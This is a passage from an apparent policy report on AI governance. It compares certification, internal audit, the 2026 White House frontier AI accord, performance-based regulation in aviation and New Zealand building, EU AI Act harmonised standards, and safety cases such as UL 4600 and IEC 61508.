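An average can also hide firms that hold a certificate but ignore the standard from day to day. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, surveyed ISO 14001-certified facilities about how they used the standard in practice. Facilities that had implemented it thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that had done so superficially, although all had passed the same kind of audit.

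Customers seem to influence how fully certified suppliers comply with a standard. In *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed certified companies in China and found that they adjusted their compliance to what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, and what penalties they expected from customers. A bank that buys an AI agent can apply this pressure by asking for the supplier's statement of applicability and latest internal audit report as well as the certificate.

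Aravind and Christmann needed data on facilities' environmental performance to show that superficial adopters did worse. There is no comparable public count of leaked records or unauthorised actions for AI. Until there is, researchers could survey firms on how closely they follow ISO/IEC 42001, but would struggle to show whether the firms that follow it have safer AI.

### Internal audit at AI companies

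Internal audit is supposed to find where daily practice differs from the documents before outsiders do. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe it as examining a company's governance, risk management and controls and reporting directly to the board. Internal audit is standard at listed companies and banks. Its staff can check throughout the year because they can see internal information that an outside evaluator can't.

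Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks at frontier developers mostly covered narrow technical matters. Specialist organisations had tested particular models for dangerous capabilities, and certifiers had examined information security. They found little evidence that anyone had checked whether a company as a whole followed its own safety policy, or how it controlled its staff's use of powerful models before release.

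The paper compares three levels at which internal auditors could work. At the model level, they check whether tests for dangerous capabilities are sound and whether filters withstand attacks. At the system level, they check what surrounds the model, such as access controls, logs and incident response. At the governance level, they check who can approve or stop a release, and whether warnings reach that person.

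Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits as the most direct and the most expensive, with findings that go out of date fastest because new methods of attack keep appearing. They rate governance audits as the least expensive and the longest to stay valid. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but if they are right, a company under pressure to save money might audit its committees every year, report truthfully that it has an internal audit function, and learn little about its models.

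Annual audits would also be slow for this industry. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that a major model came out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. More frequent audits would interrupt the safety staff being audited. Auditors who can read code and system logs produce better findings but give thieves another way in. The paper suggests a mixed team under an internal chief auditor, in which outside specialists see only the sensitive material they need.

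### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 consists largely of process requirements. Its text has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* sets out its four points, which the accord calls layers:

1. Each company puts internal controls in place to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and have to ensure that models do not break into technical systems.
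2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

President Trump signed the accord, as did Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google. The four points favor no vendor and are almost entirely neutral about method. They also assign work to identifiable bodies inside each company, which many safety pledges don't do.

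The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House then published the commitments below, which Stan lists.

| Date | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's qualifications and access, and when the audit must end |
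| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee that checks compliance | What happens if it does not meet |

Roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity are also due by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

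In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "committed" to having the minimum standards in place by the end of January, but only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then. The second wording is weaker, so a company whose committee met in March could reply that it had aimed for January.

The date for hiring an auditor is clearer than the auditor's task. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether controls are operating as intended, but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company plans to review 1 per cent of its agents' sessions and does so, the auditor can report that the control is operating as intended, even if the other 99 per cent contain serious misconduct. The December statement gives the auditor the much broader job of monitoring "model safety" but does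 not define safety. The controls are to monitor models in "critical areas", which Faisal notes nobody has yet defined.

The January standards may not solve this because they will be internal. Each company could write its own minimum, and six auditors could then reach favourable conclusions about very different levels of risk, as with Alder and Birch. The companies have a way to agree on a common minimum. According to Open Magazine, they promised in September to meet regularly to establish safety standards, and Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group.

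The second point also requires the internal team to make sure both that the controls work and that somebody repairs them when they don't. Companies usually separate these jobs, and internal auditors normally avoid responsibility for repairs because they would later have to judge their own work. A company could solve this by splitting the team, and the reference to internal auditors in the fourth point suggests that the drafters expected some separation.

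No one has announced a way to enforce any of this. Duball reports that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceptive claims to the public. The FTC would probably be the agency to act if a company announced an auditor and then gave the auditor nothing to examine.

Supporters have a reasonable case for starting this way. Trump argued that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, which is close to Coglianese and Lazer's reason for regulating management. Zuckerberg presented the accord as a beginning. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though one that left other questions about governing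 frontier AI unanswered. The December dates strengthened the supporters' case. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". On 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be newsworthy.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, accepts the accord's approach but objects that two developers could fulfil the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour, because the accord does not define who may carry them out or what independence requires. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, and reports that state what the assessor left out. Her firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain from such rules, but the accord's text does leave the gap she describes. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center,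 whom Duball quotes, rejects the approach. He argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, since the public bears the consequences of the developers' decisions.

The ISO 14001 studies give Pascal some support, because the facilities that improved were also subject to a law that inspectors enforced. Desai's objection would be easier to meet by the end of January. A minimum standard could say, "The monitoring system shall review every session in which an agent has internet access, and shall flag at least 95 of 100 violations planted by the auditor." The figures are illustrative, but an auditor could test all six companies against them, and each company could still choose how to build its monitoring system.

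## Legal outcomes met through voluntary technical standards

The minimum standards that the six companies promised for the end of January will not be backed by law. In aviation, building and European product safety, by contrast, the law states an outcome, such as a wall that keeps out the rain, and a voluntary standard describes one way to achieve it that the authorities accept. Aviation regulators call such an accepted method a means of compliance. A firm may use a different method if it can prove that the method achieves the outcome.

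Suppose a law required that customers be able to stop a payment agent before it causes serious loss, and the regulator accepted the 10-second stopping test as a means of compliance. A supplier whose agent passes the test only has to show its results, because the regulator has already agreed that passing is good enough. A supplier that relies on a spending cap has to prove both that a cap of that size prevents serious loss and that its agent never exceeds it. Both suppliers bear the burden of proof, but the first doesn't have to prove that its method is adequate, which is the harder part.

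Most firms therefore follow the standard even though it is voluntary, especially small firms that can't afford a long technical argument with a regulator. In practice, the people who write the standard decide much of what the law means.

### Small aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the design of small aeroplanes under Part 23. Until 2017, Part 23 contained many detailed design requirements, many of which assumed a conventional aeroplane with a piston engine. A maker with a new technology often had to wait for the FAA to write special conditions for that one design. An advisory committee of officials and industry, set up in 2011, proposed a rewrite in 2013 with the slogan of twice the safety at half the cost. The new rules cover aeroplanes under 19,000 pounds with no more than 19 seats (Flight Safety Foundation, *FAA Overhauls General Aviation Airworthiness Standards*,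 2016).

The new Part 23 sets the results that aircraft must achieve and leaves most of the detail to standards from ASTM International, a private standards organisation. The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) describes consensus standards as "one means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. Under rule 23.2010, a maker can propose its own method, but the FAA must accept it before the maker can use it to show compliance. *Part 23 reform*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), adds that makers could keep using the old prescriptive methods.

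The rules took effect on 30 August 2017, before the first standards were ready. According to Flying's *FAA Accepts ASTM Standards for Part 23 Aircraft*, the FAA accepted 63 means of compliance, based on 30 ASTM standards, in May 2018. This was nearly five years after the committee's report, even though the industry had a century of experience in testing its products.

### From the stall rule to the test flight

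An aeroplane stalls when its wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Near the ground, the pilot may not have enough height to recover. Rule 23.2150 requires an aeroplane to have "controllable stall characteristics" and a clear warning that gives the pilot "sufficient margin" to avoid stalling by accident. A single-engine aeroplane not certified for aerobatics must also not tend to leave controlled flight inadvertently. The word "sufficient" is too vague for an ISO standard, and a test pilot could not tell from the rule alone whether an aeroplane had passed.

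The old Part 23 set numerical limits. In a wings-level stall, for instance, the pilot had to be able to prevent more than 15 degrees of roll or yaw by normal use of the controls. These limits are now in ASTM standard F3180, which the FAA accepts only with changes. The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026), in force since 18 November 2026, sets the limit at 20 degrees of roll or heading change for stalls below 25,000 feet. In a turning stall, the aeroplane may not bank more than 60 degrees in the direction of the turn or roll past level the other way. The old rule allowed 30 degrees the other way, so the FAA has relaxed one limit and tightened another without rewriting the law.

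Even here, some judgement remains, because a test pilot who considers the roll control adequate may still find the aeroplane's behaviour acceptable if it rolls past level.

A maker can propose another way to meet the stall rule, but the FAA rules out "descent arrest systems", such as a parachute that lowers the whole aeroplane to the ground. The rule is meant to keep the aeroplane from leaving controlled flight, and a parachute doesn't do that, even though it may save everyone on board. If the rule had instead required that the occupants survive a loss of control, a parachute might have been enough. The outcome a rule requires therefore limits which methods can meet it, even when the rule mentions no method.

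The FAA also keeps control over what its private partner, ASTM, writes. It replaces individual clauses and tells manufacturers to read "shall" in ASTM standards as "must". It has changed "should" to "must" in a guide on electrical loads, which makes advice compulsory for anyone who uses the guide to show compliance. It rejects a set of ASTM tables on which requirements apply to which aeroplanes, and decides that itself. A notice from the FAA (2024) accepts only specified revisions of the standards, so a later change by an ASTM committee has no legal effect until the agency has reviewed it. The notice also includes a table that matches each regulation to a section of the standard.

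The accepted methods are for traditional aeroplanes, so a novel design needs individual evaluation and perhaps a modified method. The makers that the reform was supposed to help most therefore still face the most work. No one appears to have published a before-and-after study of accidents or certification costs under the new Part 23. Such a study would be difficult because small aeroplanes fly for decades and most of those in service predate the rewrite. For now, the case for the reform rests on its logic and on the FAA's ability to check each design before the maker can sell it.

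### The leaking homes of New Zealand

New Zealand applied the same idea to its buildings 25 years earlier, with much weaker checking. The Building Act 1991 and the building code of 1992 replaced local by-laws that had prescribed materials and dimensions. The code required roofs and exterior walls to "prevent the penetration of water that could cause undue dampness" or damage to the building. A separate durability clause required structural framing to last at least 50 years and most wall claddings at least 15.

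A builder could satisfy the code by following an Acceptable Solution, a detailed method published by the national regulator, the Building Industry Authority. The local council then had to accept the design. A builder could instead propose an "alternative solution", but had to give the council reasonable grounds to believe it would meet the code. The evidence was often the manufacturer's own literature or an appraisal from BRANZ, the country's building research organisation. The authority could also accredit a product, which councils then had to accept.

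The council inspected the work unless the owner or developer hired a private certifier. Certifiers competed with the council and with one another on price and speed, so one that failed too many of a developer's houses risked losing business.

In the 1990s, many buyers wanted Mediterranean-style houses with smooth plastered walls, little or no roof overhang, and enclosed balconies. Builders often fixed the cladding directly to the timber frame, without a gap for water to drain. Rain entered around windows and balconies and stayed there. Many frames were untreated pine, which rots quickly when wet, and the plaster hid the damage for years.

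In a 2009 study for the government, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes built between 1992 and 2008 had the problem, and put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion, or roughly NZ$270,000 per home. The estimate ranged from 22,000 to 89,000 homes, because nobody can see rot behind plaster without opening the wall. Many developers had wound up the companies that built the homes. Owners who sued often recovered money only from the council, and many paid for the repairs themselves.

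### Was it the wording or the checking?

The Building Industry Authority appointed a group under Don Hunn, a former head of New Zealand's public service, to conduct the official inquiry. The *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (2002) found failures throughout the system: designers left out details, builders did not know how to install the new claddings, inspectors missed the defects, and the regulator was slow to respond. The report recommended better technical documents and better inspection. It did not conclude that New Zealand should have kept its prescriptive rules, or call for an end to the performance code.

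The political scientist Peter May (2003) similarly argued in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* that the country had loosened its rules without making anyone sufficiently accountable for the results. An inspector could compare a wall with a drawing under the old by-laws, but the new code required someone to judge whether an unfamiliar wall would still be dry in 15 years. Councils often lacked the expertise to make that judgement, and certifiers had a commercial reason not to inspect too closely.

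The wording was partly at fault, though. "Undue dampness" has no numerical limit or test, and no short test could show that framing would last 50 years. A council officer who doubted a new cladding could not point to a threshold it had failed.

Houses built by the officially accepted method also failed. In 1995 a revised national standard allowed untreated kiln-dried pine in wall framing, and the authority later cited that standard as a way to meet the durability clause. Builders who followed it exactly put up frames that rotted once water got in, so the freedom to choose other methods can't explain this part of the disaster. When a regulator accepts a standard, any mistake in it spreads to every firm that follows it, whereas a mistake in one firm's alternative method affects only that firm's customers.

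Thousands of apartments around Vancouver, Canada, many with similar plastered walls, also leaked in the 1980s and 1990s, under a building code that was still largely prescriptive. A prescriptive code evidently doesn't prevent this kind of failure when inspectors and builders misunderstand a new type of wall.

New Zealand's remedy also supports May, because the country kept the outcome in its law and changed the standard and the checking. The code's sentence about water stayed almost the same. But the Building Act 2004 abolished the authority, required councils to be accredited for building control work, and introduced licences for builders. Builders went back to treated timber. A new Acceptable Solution scored each wall for features such as wind exposure, eaves width and complexity, and required a drained cavity behind the cladding when the score was high.

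In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese argued that rules that set required results owe their good reputation more to theory than to evidence, and that they work only if a regulator can specify the right result, measure it and monitor it. In one of his examples, US law limited the nitrogen oxides that a car could emit and left the technology to the maker. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

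Volkswagen's case differs from New Zealand's because the emission limit was exact and the test was well established. The company exploited the difference between test conditions and driving on the road. A regulator that accepts a standard test for AI models has to expect the same problem and check products in use as well as before sale.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The European Union has used the two-layer arrangement for products since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that this policy confined legislation to "essential requirements" and left technical details to European standards. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, extends the policy from products such as toys and lifts to software that makes decisions about people.

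Most of the Act's detailed duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or assesses applicants for loans, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The bank's loan-scoring model would be high-risk, but its customer-service agent probably would not. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the Act's term for the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

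The essential requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They are as open-ended as the New Zealand clause on dampness. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy without specifying the level or how to measure it.

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write harmonised standards, which are European standards made at the Commission's request to support a law. The Commission reviews each finished standard and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that conforms to a cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's 2025 request limits this presumption to the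 requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", so a standard on logging gives no protection in a dispute about biased data.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe the presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of evidence. A provider that follows a standard can point to a shared method that the Commission has already reviewed, instead of inventing its own proof that its method is adequate. Assessors also don't have to judge evidence that they can't easily compare. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to articles of the law, and a vague mapping weakens the presumption. An authority can still act against a system that follows the standard, but it has to show that the system breaks the law.

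The Commission has less control over the text than the FAA, which replaces clauses it objects to. The Commission can comment on drafts, refuse to cite a standard or withdraw the citation, but it says it has no power to interfere with the technical content if the standard meets the legal and procedural conditions.

The Commission has already found ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard under which Alder and Birch were both certified, unsuitable for meeting Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It cited "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. The Act defines risk in terms of harm, whereas ISO's management standards relate it to uncertainty in general, including uncertainty about a firm's own objectives. A provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still has to prove separately that it complies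 with Article 17.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Many high-risk systems can be sold without a third-party check by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. Under Article 43, whether a system needs this check depends on its type and, in one case, on whether standards exist.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
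| Stand-alone high-risk uses other than biometrics, such as CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems for which the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems without such standards or specifications, or with only partial use of them | A notified body |
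| AI in products that other EU laws already cover, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

For a CV-sorting system, the presumption therefore affects a check that the provider carries out on itself. No outsider has to agree with the provider's interpretation of "appropriate" before the product reaches customers. National authorities can inspect later, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm. Unlike the White House accord, the Act has penalties, but much of the checking happens after sale, as it did with New Zealand's rotting walls.

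Biometric providers have a strong reason to want standards, because a provider that fully applies them can avoid assessment by a notified body. This rule makes sense if the standard contains clear tests that any competent person can apply, but it would be risky if the standard left the important choices to the provider.

### One standard in the Official Journal

The Commission made its request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026). In February 2025 the Commission had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each covered.

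CEN and CENELEC normally hold a public enquiry on a draft standard, revise it in response to comments, and then put it to a formal vote of their national members. Under an emergency measure taken in October 2025, they may skip the vote if the enquiry is positive and address any comments from it in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves months, but a standard could acquire legal effect while its drafters are still working on the objections to it.

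The first result was EN 18286, a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. The Official Journal cited the standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A week later, European Parliament Research counted it as the only harmonised standard under the Act, and it was apparently still the only one in early December.

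A list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, shows what else is on the way. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Main article of the Act | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published and cited |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
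| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft |

The same list also includes a published technical report on environmentally sustainable AI and a published standard on the competence of AI ethicists. Publication alone doesn't create a presumption of conformity, and neither document is a cited standard under the Act.

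The one standard that providers can rely on, EN 18286, covers how a firm organises itself. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, describes EN 18286 as aligned with Article 17. The standard gives no presumption that a system is accurate, secure or free of unlawful bias. It also would not let a biometric provider avoid a notified body, because Article 43 refers to the requirements for the system itself. The Commission's review checklist calls for requirements on a product's design and properties rather than a firm's competence or resources. Article 17 requires a management system, which leaves little room for product requirements in this standard, but most of the standards that would set them are still in draft.

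Bisconti and Galisai give a reason the remaining standards may also omit numerical thresholds. A general AI standard can require a firm to test for errors, but it can't set an error rate that suits every use. A miss rate tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the methods and the evidence, and that separate documents for each sector set the thresholds. Until those documents exist, a provider could follow a cited standard and still choose its own threshold, much as Alder and Birch did.

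By October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It relies instead on a code of practice, which, unlike a harmonised standard, gives no presumption of conformity.

### How missing standards delayed the law

Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that, with the first date approaching and no standards available, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. The Commission also proposed final dates after which the duties would apply regardless.

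Parliament and the member states removed the link but kept the dates. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, 12 months later than before. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have applied.

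Missing standards were an important reason for the delay, but not the only one. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the "delayed preparation of standards" as well as delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment, and concludes that compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise attributes the postponement partly to a wish to give companies the standards before the duties begin.

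The law could have taken effect without the standards. The Act allows a provider to prove compliance in its own way, and a large developer could have paid lawyers and engineers to do so. But a small maker of CV-sorting software would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant and risk a fine if an authority disagreed. The postponement shows that a voluntary standard can become a practical condition for applying the law. Critics can reasonably object that the public waited longer for protection because private committees were late.

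The legislators reduced that dependence by choosing fixed dates. Under the Commission's proposal, a slow committee could have delayed the duties until the final dates, and companies on the committee could have gained from the delay. Now the duties begin on the same day whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards aren't ready, providers will have to prove compliance by other means or persuade the legislators to postpone the duties again.

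### Who should decide what counts as fair?

The Act also asks standards bodies to help with requirements that protect fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, objects to this. *Big Tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* quotes the group's researcher Bram Vranken, who told Euronews that delegating public policy to a private body was "deeply problematic". He argued that the EU was using standards for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias.

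The group took its case to the Ombudsman in July 2025. The European Court of Justice had held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and the group argued that the public should therefore be able to see who writes them and what happens in the meetings. In 2024 the court also held that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards.

The Commission replied that a standard has legal effect only once it is cited, so the right of access to law doesn't extend to drafts and minutes. It described the safeguards around the private work: seven of its officials follow the AI committee as non-voting observers, the public can comment on drafts, the Commission reviews each final text, and Parliament and the member states can object to a standard even after its citation. The Commission also considers it reasonable for industry to be actively involved, since the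 work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards.

The Ombudsman largely accepted this on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Her finding concerns the Commission's conduct and leaves open whether a technical committee should decide questions about rights.

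Suppose a CV-sorting system recommends 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 equally qualified women for interview. The women's rate is 80 per cent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies have used, a ratio below 80 per cent is evidence of discrimination, so this system would just pass. European courts have no fixed ratio. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that European judges deliberately decide such cases in context, and that a single statistical threshold can't reproduce their judgements.

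If a committee wrote the 80 per cent figure into a standard and the Commission cited that standard, authorities would presume that this system met the Act's requirement on bias. A rejected applicant could still sue under equality law, because the presumption covers only the AI Act. But the committee would have decided how much inequality a regulator should normally tolerate. If the committee left the figure out, each provider would make that judgement itself, with no outside check before sale.

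Engineers and statisticians are well placed to make the technical decisions, such as how many CVs a test needs, how to match the applicants' qualifications, and how to report uncertainty. Equality experts need a say too, because these choices affect the result. How large a gap is acceptable is a different kind of question. Legislators or courts could decide it, and the committee could then specify how to measure the gap.

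Article 41 of the Act provides a public alternative by allowing the Commission to adopt its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. Providers that follow them also get a presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. If it did write them, officials would have to choose the threshold themselves or explain why they had left it to the provider.

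## Requirements that ask the developer for a safety argument

A provider with no harmonised standard to follow has to prove in its own way that its system meets the AI Act. Other industries have an established form for such proofs, called a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A law or standard that requires a safety case can let the developer choose both the technology and the method of proof, but someone then has to judge whether the argument is sound.

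Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and 167 people died. Under regulations from 1992, the operator of an installation in British waters must get the safety regulator to accept its safety case before starting work. The regulator can therefore keep a platform shut without choosing the operator's equipment.

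### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a top claim that states what is safe, for which use, and against which harms. The author divides this claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and supports each with evidence such as test results or maintenance records. The author also explains why the evidence supports the claim, and lists the assumptions, the conditions that the case relies on but doesn't prove.

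A reviewer then looks for defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or mean that the evidence doesn't support it. The developer has to answer each one by changing the system, adding evidence or narrowing the claim. If a doubt remains, a named person has to accept the risk.

Safety arguments often leave out why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example that cites evidence directly for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. If a model fails 50 hacking exercises, the author still has to explain why it would also fail against a real network.

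*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is unconditionally safe, claims that it is safe under stated constraints, and claims that depend on what it can or can't do. A claim about constraints is usually the easiest to support when the use is narrow, because the developer needs evidence about the constraints rather than everything the model might do.

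### A short case for the payment agent

Suppose the company whose agent pays invoices makes this top claim: "No single fault in the agent will cost us more than €60,000 in its first year." The figures in this example are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment passes through a gateway | Hired security testers failed to get round it | Nobody gives the agent a second set of bank credentials |
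| The gateway releases at most €20,000 a day | 500 tests of the gateway's code | Nobody raises the limit without approval |
| Staff find a fault and stop the agent within three days (the weakest link) | Staff found 38 of 40 wrong payments that a manager had planted | Somebody checks the payments every working day |

Three days at €20,000 a day gives the €60,000. An ordinary weekend stays within that amount, because staff check the payments from Friday, Saturday and Sunday on Monday morning. A reviewer would notice that the agent could pay out €100,000 over Easter, when nobody checks payments for the five days between Thursday morning and Tuesday morning. The company can fix this by programming the gateway to stop after three days without a signed check.

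The third sub-claim is still the weakest after that repair. Suppose the two payments that staff missed were small overcharges on genuine invoices. A fault that added 2 per cent to every invoice would cost about €400 a day and pass €60,000 after 150 days without anyone noticing. More tests of the gateway wouldn't help, so the company has to either compare every payment automatically with the original order or narrow its top claim to faults that staff can see.

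None of the sub-claims is about the model's competence or honesty. If the company bought a different model, it could keep the first two sub-claims but would need new evidence for the third, because the new model's mistakes might be harder to spot.

### UL 4600: a list of things to argue about

UL, a US safety organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020 for vehicles that drive without a human supervisor. The standard requires the developer to write a safety case and lists what the argument must address, including sensing, machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of people near the vehicle. It doesn't prescribe cameras, laser sensors or any particular software, and it doesn't set a pass mark such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable and has to justify the figure.

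A requirement for a "convincing" argument would fail ISO's rule that requirements be verifiable. The list partly solves this problem, because an assessor can verify that a developer has dealt with a listed topic. Some topics are mandatory, but the developer can leave out others if it explains why they don't apply. For example, a company whose shuttles never leave a university campus could explain that motorway driving doesn't apply.

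UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessment, and an assessor who finds the argument inadequate can refuse to confirm conformity. The assessor may work for the developer but must be independent of the team that built the vehicle. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, an assessment by the developer's own employee would be a first-party check.

After release, the developer has to keep measuring whether its claims are true. If the safety case relies on the vehicle noticing cyclists at 60 metres and fleet data show that it often notices them only at 30, the claim has failed even if nobody has been hurt. This makes UL 4600 more demanding than a one-off approval. But two developers could accept different levels of risk, as Alder and Birch did, and still both conform.

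### IEC 61508: failure rates for safety systems

IEC 61508 sets numerical safety targets for electronic and programmable systems that protect people, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of dangerous failure rates.

| Level | System needed no more than once a year: average probability that it fails when needed | System needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
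|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in the tank becomes dangerous once every ten years, and the operator will tolerate an explosion no more than once in 20,000 years. The valve system may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which is in the SIL 3 band. The operator sets the tolerable risk, often within limits from a regulator, and the standard converts it into a level. An assessor can reject the supplier's evidence that the system reaches that level. Higher levels require a more independent assessor, and SIL 4 requires one from a separate organisation.

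These bands suit hardware best, because engineers can measure how quickly a valve or relay wears out. Software fails when an input triggers a flaw, not from wear, so for software IEC 61508 mainly requires development methods that become stricter at higher levels. Engineers write a specification, trace each requirement to the code, and review and test the code against the specification.

A learned model doesn't fit this method. No line of its code specifies how to recognise a person, and developers often train a model because nobody could write the specification. Its failure rate depends heavily on conditions. A vision system that misses one worker in 100,000 in daylight might miss one in 50 in fog. Retraining can change the model's behaviour in any situation, which weakens the earlier evidence. Tests alone can't support a claim at the higher levels, because they would have to run for an impractical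 number of hours without a failure. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

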